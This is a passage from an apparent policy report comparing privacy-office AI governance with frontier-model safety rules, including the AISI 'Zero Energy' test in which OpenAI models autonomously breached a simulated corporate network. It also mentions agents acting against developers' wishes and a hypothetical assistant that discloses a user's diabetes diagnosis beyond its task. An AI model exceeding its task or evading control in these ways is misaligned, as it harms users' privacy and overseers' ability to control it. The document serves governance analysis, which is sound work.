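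Most of the transfer seems to have happened early. In the 2023 survey, AI governance rose from ninth to second among privacy departments' strategic priorities within a year, and 57% had already taken on the work, according to the IAPP. An infographic for the resulting report, the IAPP's *Professionalizing Organizational AI Governance Report* (2024), puts the share at 63%. A year later the share was 55%, so it had not grown. The IAPP has not published a comparable figure for 2026. Its *Organizational Digital Governance Report* for 2025 contains another 68% figure, but according to Captain Compliance's *IAPP's 2025 Organizational Digital Governance Report*, this is the share of organisations that include AI in their overall governance framework, regardless of who does the work.

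### More duties, smaller teams

Companies mostly gave AI governance to people they already employed. Only 8% of the organisations in the IAPP's 2024 survey were recruiting AI governance professionals, and 64% of respondents thought the budget for the work was too small. On average, respondents expected to need about ten people for AI governance in the following year, and only 10 of 671 said they would need no additional staff.

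Privacy staff were already busy. The average organisation in the IAPP's data handled 4,935 privacy requests and reviews in 2023, including people's requests for their data, impact assessments, checks on suppliers and complaints. This work would take one or two full-time employees if each item took half an hour, or seven if each took two and a half hours. Large consumer companies raise the average, but even a modest office would have had little time to learn about machine learning.

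ISACA (2026) surveyed more than 1,800 privacy professionals and found that the median privacy team had shrunk from eight people to five in a year. The previous survey, *Exploring the State of Privacy in 2025* (ISACA, 2025), had reported a drop from nine to eight. Half the 2026 respondents expected their budget to shrink over the next twelve months. Those who saw skills gaps in the profession most often cited technical expertise.

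Different people answer ISACA's survey each year, and more replies from small organisations would lower the median even if nobody lost a job. Some companies may also have moved privacy staff into separate AI teams. Still, if employers had given privacy offices the resources to do a second job, one would expect the median to rise, not fall. At a five-person office, one employee who spends two days a week on AI reviews uses 8% of the team's time, leaving less for its other work.

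Privacy staff also lacked a good way to tell whether their AI work succeeded. In the 2024 survey, the most common obstacle to reporting on AI governance was a lack of tangible metrics, cited by 61% of respondents. The most common obstacles to doing the work, each at 49%, were poor understanding of AI and of the organisation's legal duties concerning it. Without tangible metrics, an office can still count completed assessments and training sessions, as privacy offices had long done, but these counts may reflect only the symbolic compliance that Edelman found among employers.

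### Mastercard's programme

The payment company Mastercard is the IAPP's best example of a privacy programme that became an AI programme. Its privacy and data strategy teams worked together on GDPR compliance and saw early that they would need rules for AI. In 2022, after almost five years of cooperation, Mastercard combined them into a central AI governance programme. The programme's core team includes lawyers, compliance officers, policy specialists and data scientists.

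The team screens AI projects throughout the company and concentrates on those that use personal information or might affect people, society or Mastercard's reputation. Specialists join a review as needed, such as an intellectual property lawyer when a project raises a copyright question. Potentially high-risk projects go to a council of senior executives led by the chief privacy officer and the chief AI and data officer. The team and the council then advise the department on what it must do to reduce the risk.

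This procedure closely resembles a good data protection impact assessment (DPIA), with early screening, a fuller review of risky cases and a list of measures. But Mastercard supplemented its existing privacy team with people who understood models, and it made a technology executive equal to the privacy chief on the council. The published account contains no figures on how many projects the council changed or stopped, so it does not show how well the arrangement works.

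IBM assigned responsible AI to its Chief Privacy Office, which it later renamed the Office of Privacy and Responsible Technology. The office extended the system it had built to track privacy assessments and GDPR compliance to cover AI. At Randstad, an employment agency, the legal and data protection department noticed the legal implications of machine learning in 2018 and has run AI governance since then, with a data ethics team.

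Boston Consulting Group, a management consultancy, instead has a chief AI ethics officer and a council of executives oversee its AI programme. Its staff assess six kinds of risk: data protection, business, technical, security, legal and ethical. TELUS, a Canadian telecommunications company, governs AI through its data and trust office but also lets any employee join a "purple team", a method taken from computer security. The team attacks new AI tools before release and helps fix the weaknesses it finds.

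All these companies agreed to describe their programmes to the IAPP, and an organisation whose privacy office had handled AI badly would be unlikely to volunteer. Their examples do show that privacy departments can lead the work, usually with outside specialists, but at most companies in the survey the team would be too small to hire such specialists.

### What the exam covers

The AIGP syllabus is the most detailed statement of what the IAPP thinks AI governance involves. The IAPP's *Q1 2025 Annual Updates* reports that the syllabus went from seven domains to four in February 2025, and that new versions of the exam were introduced with 100 questions. Candidates have three hours, including an optional break. Fifteen questions are trials that do not count towards the result. The current edition, which took effect in February 2026, has the four domains below.

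| Domain | Scored questions | Familiar to a privacy officer | Mostly new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundations of AI governance | 16–20 | Policies, staff training, roles, checks on suppliers | How AI differs from other software |
| Laws, standards and frameworks | 19–23 | Privacy law | Discrimination, copyright and product liability law; the AI Act; technical standards |
| Governing AI development | 21–25 | Impact assessments, records of where data came from | Testing plans, decisions to release a model, monitoring it afterwards |
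| Governing AI deployment and use | 21–25 | Impact assessments, contracts, unexpected later uses | Choosing a type of model, audits, adversarial testing |

Only 4 to 6 questions cover privacy law, about one in seventeen of the scored questions. A specialist in the GDPR who knew nothing else would fail. Much more of the syllabus covers the AI Act, other laws that apply to AI, and standards such as the risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

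The privacy profession's methods appear far more often than its law. Impact assessment comes up under privacy law, when a company designs a model, and when a company chooses one to deploy. Documentation comes up at almost every stage, including design, training, testing, release and incidents. An experienced privacy manager would therefore recognize the style of work in many questions that never mention personal data.

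Many of these procedures also resemble those used in safety inspection. As with the AI Act's paperwork, their similarity to data protection procedures therefore does not prove that they came from data protection.

The examples within broader topics include several subjects from AI safety and security: misalignment (an AI system pursuing goals its developers did not intend), red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), and agentic architectures (which let a model take actions with tools). A candidate could get one question on these subjects or none.

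The syllabus does not cover thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the levels of ability at which a developer should add safeguards or withhold a model. The omission is reasonable for people who review a hospital's booking software or a retailer's chatbot, who are probably most of the candidates. It is harder to justify in a domain on AI development, which also covers the decision to release a model. A certified professional could know how to prepare a model's documentation for release without having studied what level of ability should prevent that release.

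The exam's multiple-choice format also limits what it can test. It can test whether a candidate knows what a bias test is for, but not whether the candidate could notice that an engineer had run it on the wrong population. The IAPP's *AIGP Study Guide* (2026) describes the certificate as showing a "fundamental understanding" of the subject, and employers who treat it as proof of technical skill will expect too much from its holders.

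### Keep, learn, redirect and buy

In a 2026 article for the IAPP, Teresa Troester-Falk proposes that privacy officers who receive AI governance "as one large, undifferentiated assignment" sort it into work to keep, learn, redirect and buy. Troester-Falk helped develop Nymity's ideas on accountability and now runs a privacy business. The hospital from earlier sections, which uses software to predict missed appointments, can show how the division works.

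The privacy office keeps tasks it already knows how to do. At the hospital, it would check whether the software needs patients' diagnoses, review the supplier's contract and write the DPIA. Troester-Falk recommends starting with an inventory of such procedures, so that the office can extend them instead of rebuilding them under new names.

A privacy office must learn enough about AI to ask questions that its standard form leaves out. If a patient asks a hospital to delete a record, the office knows how to find copies in the hospital's databases, but it may not think to ask whether the supplier used the record to train a model. The usual deletion clause in the contract may require something the supplier cannot do. In Troester-Falk's view, the privacy officer should ask what deletion means for this particular system and how the supplier can prove it happened, but is not expected to design a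 solution.

The privacy office should pass other tasks to the departments responsible for them. The office may require a test of whether the predictions are less accurate for patients from some districts, but data scientists should choose the method and run the test. Security staff should look for ways to manipulate the system, and engineers should control what an agent can access. Troester-Falk advises recording each handover in the governance documents, because verbal agreements rarely last when people leave or departments reorganise.

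Finally, the organisation can buy tools and outside help, such as an independent audit or software that monitors the model's performance. The privacy office helps define what the product must do and checks whether the supplier's answers are credible. To do this, it needs the technical knowledge from the second category and must know who will operate the product after the purchase.

The division improves on Tanriverdi's argument because, under it, privacy staff should refuse some of the work. In Abbott's terms, Troester-Falk proposes a settlement in which the privacy office controls part of the task and advises on the rest. The main difficulty, which Troester-Falk also recognises, is that many organisations have nobody else to give the work to. A private hospital may have no data scientists and only two security staff, who spend their days resetting passwords and fixing laptops. If the privacy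 officer declines to do bias testing, it may not happen, but an officer who takes it on has less time for privacy duties and may do the test badly.

### When a DPO decides about AI

In Europe, giving AI governance to the privacy office can also break the law, because Article 38(6) of the GDPR requires that a data protection officer's other duties not cause a conflict of interests. An American chief privacy officer is a manager, and a company may give that person any decision.

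The leading case concerns X-FAB Dresden, a semiconductor manufacturer whose DPO also chaired its works council, the elected body that represents employees. The company removed the DPO in December 2017 at the request of a German data protection authority, and the officer sued. In February 2023 the Court of Justice held that a conflict may exist if a DPO's other duties involve determining the purposes and methods of processing personal data. National courts must apply this test case by case, considering the organisation's structure and internal rules. In June 2023 Germany's Federal Labour Court decided that the two posts were incompatible, because the works council decides which employee data to request and how to use them.

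The same test applies to AI. The hospital's DPO may review the prediction software, recommend removing diagnoses and tell the board that the plan is unlawful. But if the DPO chairs a committee that chooses the software and approves the use of diagnoses, the DPO has helped determine how the hospital processes personal data and would then have to monitor that decision independently. It is safer for another manager to chair the committee and for the DPO to attend as a non-voting adviser.

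Formally heading another department can also create a conflict of interest for a DPO. In 2020 the Belgian authority fined the telecoms company Proximus €50,000 because its DPO also headed compliance, risk management and audit. The authority reasoned that the head of a department decides how it uses personal data, even if the department's purpose is to check other people's work. These three departments are also obvious places to put AI governance.

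The court's test applies only to personal data. A DPO at an engineering firm could approve software that looks for cracks in turbine blades without determining how the firm processes information about people. Article 38 would still separately require the firm to leave the DPO enough time and resources for data protection.

There was already evidence that many DPOs lacked those resources. In 2023, data protection authorities across the European Economic Area questioned organisations and DPOs about the role and received more than 17,000 replies. Their joint report, which the European Data Protection Board published in January 2024, found that some organisations had failed to appoint a required DPO, while others gave theirs too little time, training or staff. It also found that some DPOs had conflicting roles and some did not report to the highest level of management.

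Those answers predate most companies' AI programmes. If a part-time DPO has since become the AI lead as well, the organisation may have weakened its data protection in order to govern AI. A large company can avoid this by hiring a second person. A small one might do better to make the operations manager responsible for AI and let the DPO criticise the decisions.

### Whose ideas the privacy staff use

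The surveys and case studies support the claim that privacy staff got much of the work, but they do not show that the privacy profession's ideas determined the priorities of AI governance. Similarly, when a lawyer manages a factory's fire safety programme, it is lawyers' work only in a limited sense, because engineers decided what makes a building safe.

The strongest evidence of the profession's influence is in company procedures. According to the IAPP, organisations that build AI governance on a privacy programme commonly add AI questions to their existing forms. IBM's tracking system and Mastercard's reviews developed in much the same way. The work in these companies went from inventory to assessment to measures and records, an order that would probably have been different if their model testing teams had started the work.

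Some AI governance practices came from fields other than privacy. In 2011, American bank regulators told banks to keep an inventory of their statistical models and to have people independent of the developers test them, so a bank's list of AI systems may come from that guidance rather than from the GDPR's requirement to keep records of processing. Red teaming came from the military and computer security. The AI Act's conformity assessment, which privacy officers may help prepare, is a product safety procedure.

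Supporters of the profession sometimes credit it with ideas it borrowed. Disparate impact assessments, which check whether a neutral rule harms one group more than others, use an idea that American courts have developed in employment discrimination cases since the 1970s. Privacy advocates helped bring that idea into debates about algorithms. Troester-Falk, however, includes these assessments among the work that privacy staff have done for decades, citing as an early example a 2016 US Federal Trade Commission report that applied existing civil rights law to decisions based on big data.

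The privacy profession has had much less influence on rules for the most capable models. Cobun Zweifel-Keegan, who directs the IAPP's Washington office, described these rules to the association's members in *Everyone is talking about recursive self-improvement* on 4 December 2026. The first frontier AI laws, such as California's SB 53, treat a model as something to be reviewed at set points in its development, while the newest proposals would regulate how fast developers may advance. Zweifel-Keegan was reporting on an agenda that other people had set. A company's privacy officer has little part in carrying it out, because it depends on capability evaluations. AI developers' own researchers and specialist institutes run these tests of what a model can do.

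## Dangerous capabilities and the rules for frontier models, 2023 to 2026

While privacy offices were adding AI questions to their forms, AI developers and safety researchers were working out a different way to govern the most capable models, based on what a model can do regardless of the data that went into it. Researchers test the model for dangerous abilities, and the developer decides in advance which safeguards each level of ability requires. More recently, developers have begun to write formal arguments that it is safe to continue. The EU and California have put parts of this system into law, with very little input from data protection professionals.

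### Capability evaluations

A capability evaluation tests whether a model can carry out a dangerous task, such as breaking into a computer or helping someone make a biological weapon. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, a small non-profit, the Alignment Research Center, tested whether the model could copy itself to other machines and acquire resources without help, and found that it could not. Two months later, Toby Shevlane of Google DeepMind and colleagues from several laboratories and universities argued in *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks* (2023) that developers should run such tests during training and before release, and let the results influence their decisions about both.

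Britain set up a public body for this work in 2023, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI). According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI studied more than 30 frontier systems in about two years, in areas including cyberattacks, chemistry and biology.

Private evaluators do similar work. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares that model with OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol. In one set of tasks, the models had to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra's success rate was 63% on easy tasks and 39% on hard ones, compared with 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any task in the top category, "elite". The older model did slightly better on hard tasks than on easy ones, so the difficulty ratings are a poor guide to how well a model will do.

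A success in such a test is also more informative than a failure. A model that breaks into a system has the ability to do so, but when a model fails, the testers may have given it too little time or the wrong tools, and a patient criminal might get better results from it.

### Thresholds that trigger safeguards

Developers connect these tests to decisions through what the writer Holden Karnofsky called if-then commitments, which require a company to have certain protections in place if a model reaches a certain level of ability. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has four levels modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle germs (Yew and Judge, 2025, *Anti-Regulatory AI*). OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework on 18 December 2023, according to the entry *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* in AGORA, a database of AI rules. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024,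 16 companies promised governments that they would publish such thresholds and would not develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below them.

OpenAI's current *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release. A model that reaches Critical also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. For computer attacks, a model reaches Critical if, without human help, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems. It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

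OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and recommends approval, more testing or stronger protection. The company's leadership makes the decision, and a board committee oversees it. Like a data protection officer (DPO), the group advises, but its role is set by company policy rather than by law.

GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical. The company had at first said only that it could not rule out that level. After further evaluations, it confirmed the rating in *Path to Astra* on 1 September 2026 and said that the model required stronger safeguards.

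### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire of 1988, which killed 167 people. Operators had to persuade the regulator that their platforms were safe enough, and following a checklist was not sufficient.

Joshua Clymer and colleagues adapted the method to AI in *Safety Cases* (2024), which distinguished several arguments a developer might make. The simplest is inability, meaning that the model cannot cause the harm even if it or its user tries. Another is control, meaning that the model could cause the harm but outside measures, such as monitoring and restricted access, would prevent it.

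Suppose a developer claims that releasing its model will not lead to a successful attack on a company network. As long as the model fails every relevant evaluation, the developer can argue that it isn't capable enough to cause one. Once the model succeeds, the developer has to show instead that its safeguards withstand people who try to get around them. This is much harder to prove, because the developer must anticipate what attackers will try.

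Safety cases for AI are still at an early stage. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes that developers have structured safety documents before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that they will be difficult to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that nobody has studied before.

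### The EU's rules on systemic risk

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". This means a risk that comes from the most advanced capabilities and could spread widely, with serious effects on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Under Article 51, the law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its developer used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train it. A common estimate of the number of operations is six times the number of weights times the number of tokens, the fragments of text in the training data. For a model with 200 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens, this gives:

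6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25

The model is therefore just over the threshold. Taylor Wessing, a law firm, explains that a provider can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size, and that the Commission can update the criteria. The threshold is easy to check early, but it measures only the computing used in training, and two models trained with the same amount may differ greatly in what they can do.

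The AI Act's *Article 55* gives the provider of such a model four duties, which have applied since August 2025:

- to evaluate the model by up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it do harm;
- to assess and reduce systemic risks from its development, sale or use;
- to record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
- to protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack.

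None of these depends on personal data. A provider whose training data contained no information about anyone would have all four duties.

The Code of Practice of July 2025 sets out what a company can do to comply. It is voluntary, but a company that does not follow it must prove compliance another way. A signatory writes a framework with its own risk levels and sends the AI Office a report on each model, normally by the time it puts the model on the market. Every signatory must consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. An earlier draft also included large-scale illegal discrimination, but the final code dropped it from the compulsory list. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

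The Code grew out of work on AI safety. Its safety chapter closely resembles the frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published. The experts who led the drafting included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of machine learning who had become prominent in debates about extreme risks, and Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, where Dafoe had worked on the same problems. Privacy professionals became involved later, as readers of the rules. The IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains the rules to the association's members and notes that the Act excludes models used only for research before they reach the market.

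That exclusion could be important, because a dangerous model can do harm inside the laboratory. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists the duties but does not settle when the exclusion applies. The Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says that a model counts as on the market if its provider builds it into a system that it sells or puts into service. There is an exception for purely internal processes, but it does not cover models with systemic risk. A developer whose own engineers use such a model every day may therefore already have the duties, while one that is still training it probably does not.

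### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure, but its main duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework that explains how they test for catastrophic risk and what they do about it. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using such models internally.

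The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must also involve a model that helps with weapons of mass destruction, evades its developer's control, or commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. Each violation of the law can cost a company up to $1 million.

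California's SB 53 is a disclosure law. Developers choose their own thresholds, and the state can penalise them for breaking their published promises, an approach that resembles the Federal Trade Commission's treatment of broken privacy promises. The state cannot refuse permission to release a model. A stronger bill, SB 1047, would have prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

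OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* addresses both laws. Its risk assessments draw on evaluations, outside research, expert advice, monitoring after release and incident investigations. OpenAI describes the framework as a public document for specific legal duties and says some of its internal practices go beyond them.

### The Zero Energy test

The best-documented example of a dangerous capability is from December 2026. AISI had built a simulated company network called Zero Energy to test whether a model could find its own way into a well-defended organisation. The imaginary company did sensitive commercial research and kept its office, management and research systems separate. Unlike AISI's earlier networks, this one had no deliberate weakness for the model to find. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

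AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test in which a model started on one computer with network access but no password for the company's systems. It had to recover the scrambled password of the research division's administrator account, which would give it control of the Windows machines there. AISI told the model only the goal. Both Astra models, made by OpenAI, succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

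| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Twelve successes is a small sample, but a model that succeeded only 78% of the time would have about a 5% chance of succeeding twelve times in a row. The models also formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier networks.

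The conditions favoured the attacker in several ways. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists AISI's caveats. The models' safeguards were off, nobody was watching the network, and one of Windows' standard protections was disabled for technical reasons. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones. The network was small and, unlike most companies' systems, did not use cloud services. But the models might have done better with a human expert or a larger budget.

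AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's Critical rating. They closely fit the second part of the definition, since the models devised an attack on a protected target when given a general goal. They are weaker evidence for the first part, because the test used one simulated network rather than many real ones. They also don't show how dangerous the public version is, since that depends on the safeguards AISI had switched off. Zero Energy therefore rebuts a safety case that the models are incapable of such attacks, but doesn't test whether safeguards would prevent them.

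### The same model in a DPIA

Suppose OpenAI had no capability evaluations and had to find this danger with a data protection impact assessment (DPIA). It would clearly need a DPIA for training the model and for running a chatbot used by hundreds of millions of people. But it would have needed much the same DPIA for GPT-5.6 Sol, which could not break into the network at all. The duty to do a DPIA comes from the data processing, which does not change when the model becomes more capable. A developer that trained an equally capable model without personal data might not need a DPIA for the training.

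The document may well also leave out the people at risk. Suppose criminals use a model to lock the computers of the private hospital from earlier sections, and a patient dies because surgeons cannot see the scans. The patient is a data subject of the hospital, but would be a data subject of the model's developer only for some reason unrelated to the death, such as being named on a web page in the training data. Article 35 first mentions risks to "natural persons", which would include the patient. But it requires an assessment of the impact "on the protection of personal data", and its list of what the assessment must contain refers to risks to data subjects. If the attackers stole turbine designs instead, there might be no data subject at all.

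Even a privacy officer who wanted to include the danger would have no way to measure it. AISI needed five months, an outside security firm and a government agency to build Zero Energy, and OpenAI had to supply versions of the models without their usual safeguards. The DPIA process provides no such test. The officer could sensibly ask the company's security researchers for their results, but the DPIA would then only record a danger that the capability evaluation had found.

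A DPIA also comes at the wrong time. A controller must finish it before the processing begins, which for training means before the model exists, so nobody can know what the model will be able to do. In April 2026 the best model AISI had tested completed AISI's older and weaker network in 3 of 10 attempts, and an assessor who planned around that result would have been badly out of date by autumn. The GDPR requires a controller to review a DPIA when the risk changes, so a careful company could reopen it after each round of testing. Specialist evaluators have trouble with timing too. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, days before its release, and published the results on 1 December, about two weeks after the release.

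A data protection impact assessment (DPIA) sets no standard that a model must meet before release, and the company has to consult the data protection authority only if it finds a high risk that it cannot reduce. A ban on processing users' data could take a chatbot offline, as happened in Italy in 2023, but it would not prevent a developer from publishing a model's weights for download if they contained no personal data.

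The GDPR does address this danger, but it puts the work on the possible victims and none on the developer of the model. The hospital must secure its patient records, report a breach, and review its own DPIA when the risk to those records changes. An attack that needs $168 of computing and no skilled attacker surely changes that risk. The National Cyber Security Centre responded to the Zero Energy results by urging organisations to reassess their resilience, which their privacy officers could help with.

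### Could a DPIA cover more?

A defender of the DPIA could reply that this reading of Article 35 is too narrow, because "rights and freedoms" has a wide meaning. According to the European authorities' guidelines on DPIAs, the phrase primarily concerns data protection and privacy but may include other fundamental rights, such as freedom of movement and the prohibition of discrimination. The GDPR's recitals list physical harm among the possible damage. When a user asks a hosted chatbot to attack a hospital, the developer processes that user's account details and conversation, and the processing contributes to the harm. On this reading, the developer should assess the risk to the patients. Article 36 supports this reading, because the authority may object in particular where a controller has "insufficiently identified or mitigated the risk".

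Italy's data protection authority stretched the law in a similar way when it acted against ChatGPT and Replika to protect children. A determined authority could probably insist that the DPIA for a chatbot discuss cyberattacks, and the company would be unwise to leave them out.

This would help most with large hosted services, where the developer holds data on every user. It would do little about a model whose weights criminals have downloaded, because they run it on their own computers and the developer processes no data. It would also give the decision to an authority that employs lawyers and some technologists but would need AISI or a similar body to tell it whether the risk was real. It would be simpler to give the power to a regulator that can order capability tests, as the AI Act does. The Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself and, if necessary, order its provider to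 restrict, withdraw or recall it. These enforcement powers have applied since August 2026.

A DPIA is much better suited to assessing the safeguards. A company that wants to stop hackers from using its model may scan every conversation, keep suspicious ones and ask some users to prove who they are. These measures affect millions of people who have done nothing wrong. Unlike a capability evaluation, a good DPIA would cover how long the company keeps the conversations, who reads them and whether a less intrusive check would work as well.

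### Procedures that both systems use

Although the privacy profession contributed little to the content of these rules, some of its working habits suit them well.

| Procedure | Under the GDPR | In the rules for frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Written evidence | DPIA and records of processing | Published framework, model report, safety case |
| Named responsibility | The controller, with a DPO to advise | The developer, with internal owners for each risk |
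| Incident reports | Personal data breaches, normally within 72 hours | Code of Practice: 2 to 15 days, by type of harm. SB 53: 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life |
| Review in advance | Before processing starts | Before release, and increasingly before further training |

The rules for frontier models resemble privacy rules mostly because both drew on older fields such as aviation and nuclear power, which already used incident reports and advance reviews. There is also some direct reuse. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* names OpenAI Ireland Limited, the Dublin subsidiary that OpenAI also uses for data protection, as the company responsible for the EU duties. An experienced privacy manager could run much of the surrounding administration, including the incident log, the yearly review of the framework and the reporting deadlines.

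The central measures need people from outside the privacy profession. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes protection at three stages. During research, the company trains its frontier models without live internet access and uses its strongest models to keep testing the barriers. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Before employees may use a model, the company tests whether it behaves as intended, and it monitors the model closely afterwards. Before public release, the company adds protection against misuse. A model is reviewed each time it moves to the next stage.

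A privacy officer would recognise the reviews and the incident procedure. The usual measures in a DPIA restrict what people do with data, through access rights, deletion dates and contracts. OpenAI's other measures act directly on the model, in case it does something its developers did not want, as some of OpenAI's agents already had. A switch that works in 35 seconds might help in that situation, where a signed form would not.

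One weakness of OpenAI's account, familiar to privacy professionals, is that the company is describing its own controls. Readers learn that safeguards and reviews exist but have to trust the company about their quality. An outside audit of procedures, like the one Facebook passed during the Cambridge Analytica affair, would not help much unless the auditors also tried to break the containment.

### Do safety evaluations weaken regulation?

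Rui-Jie Yew of Brown University and Brian Judge of the University of California, Berkeley, raise a different objection, that companies can use safety evaluations as a tool against regulation. They start from law professor Tim Wu's 2003 argument about file-sharing software, that people can use technology to reduce the burden of a law by either avoiding the law or changing it.

Yew and Judge find examples of avoidance in privacy technology. In 2018 Google and Mastercard used encryption to match the online advertisements people had seen with what they bought in shops. The companies could say that neither saw the other's customer records, while Google learned which advertisements led to purchases. The encryption protected the data, but it also supported an argument that privacy law did not fully apply.

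Yew and Judge argue that safety evaluations influence laws that have not yet been written. Companies present the tests as rigorous enough to support voluntary commitments, but too new for legislators to rely on. In a letter to California about SB 1047, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the "nascency" of the science "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Public institutes and university researchers then help improve the tests, some with money from the companies. They argue that this work makes the voluntary system look more scientific and binding rules seem less urgent. Yew and Judge compare this process to backburning, in which firefighters light a small fire to control where a larger one can spread.

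A test can measure a danger accurately and still help a company keep control of the rules. Edelman found something similar in employment law, where courts adopted firms' own procedures as the standard of fair treatment. Article 55 could lead to the same result, because companies can use the Code of Practice to show that they comply, and the Code leaves them to define their own risk levels.

Events since 2025 partly support each side. The voluntary frameworks did not prevent regulation, since both the EU and California now have binding laws on frontier models. But California's SB 53 is weaker than the bill it followed, and it largely requires companies to publish and keep to the kind of framework they were already writing. By 2026, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* was asking for more regulation, calling on governments to enact safety and security requirements and to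 strengthen the public institutions that test models before release. A company might ask for this because it fears the technology, or because it expects to shape the requirements and can afford to comply more easily than its smaller rivals.

Statements of support are therefore weak evidence, and what companies give up is better evidence. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported in August 2026 that new safety controls would increase OpenAI's computing overhead during development by 20%, and that the company was keeping some advanced training on pause. A firm that wanted only a good reputation could have done less. But these measures followed embarrassing incidents, so they don't show that the thresholds alone would have had the same effect.

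OpenAI's 2023 framework allowed it to release a model only if the risk that remained after safeguards was "medium" or lower. The 2025 version replaced that scale with a requirement that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, which the company judges for itself. It also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable protection. There may be good technical reasons for dropping the scale, because a single score for remaining risk was hard to calculate. Yew and Judge's explanation will be more convincing if companies repeatedly loosen a threshold as their models approach it, and less convincing if they delay profitable models because of a threshold and accept laws under which others choose the tests.

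The Zero Energy results can't settle the matter, because AISI and OpenAI agreed about how capable the models were. It would be more revealing if, a few days before a planned launch, a public evaluator rated a model as more dangerous than its developer did.

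## AI agents and the duties written for data processing, 2025 to 2026

Many organisations now let AI agents use their email accounts, calendars and payment cards. Under the GDPR, a controller is expected to fix a purpose before it collects data, to know who will receive the data, and to describe the planned processing in a data protection impact assessment (DPIA). If the controller relies on consent, it must tell people what they are agreeing to. A controller can do all this once for a payroll program, because the program does the same thing every month. An agent chooses its steps as it goes, so it may open different files and contact different companies when it gets the same instruction twice.

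### Booking a trip

William Malcolm, a director at the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection authority, expects personal agents to be "paying for goods, booking flights and helping with household finances", according to Biometric Update's *UK ICO launches report, unveils plans to foster responsible agentic AI*. Suppose a woman in Lisbon subscribes to such an assistant, connects it to her mailbox and bank card, and asks it for three nights in Vienna in May for less than €900.

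The assistant searches her mailbox for her passport number and also opens a letter from a clinic about her type 1 diabetes. Because she will be carrying needles, it enters the diagnosis in the special assistance box on the airline's form. It then tells the hotel that she is diabetic and needs a fridge for her insulin, and saves the diagnosis for future trips.

| Step | Controller | Legal basis | Does the purpose still hold? | What an earlier DPIA could foresee |
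|---|---|---|---|---|
| She gives the instruction | The assistant company | Its contract with her | Yes, though "arrange a trip" is broad | That people will book travel |
| The assistant searches the mailbox | The assistant company | Contract for her travel details; legitimate interests for other people's emails; explicit consent for health data | Only for messages that bear on the trip | That mailboxes contain health data, but not which letters it will open |
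| It tells the airline | The company for sending the diagnosis, the airline for keeping it | Explicit consent | Arguably, if the airline needs to know about the needles | That a free-text box invites medical details |
| It tells the hotel | The company for sending the diagnosis, the hotel for keeping it | Explicit consent | For the fridge, but not for the diagnosis | That hotels will receive data, but not which hotels or what they will ask |
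| It saves the diagnosis | The assistant company | Explicit consent | Not for unrelated tasks | That facts will pass from one task to another |

The woman is probably not a controller, because the GDPR exempts purely personal or household activities. The company is a controller, at least for running the service, because it decided which tools the assistant has and how long its memory lasts. The company might argue that it is only a processor following her instructions, but she never asked for the clinic's letter to be opened. If her employer had bought the assistant for business trips, the employer would be the controller and the company would normally be its processor. In both cases, no one at the company or the employer decided to tell a hotel in Vienna about her diabetes.

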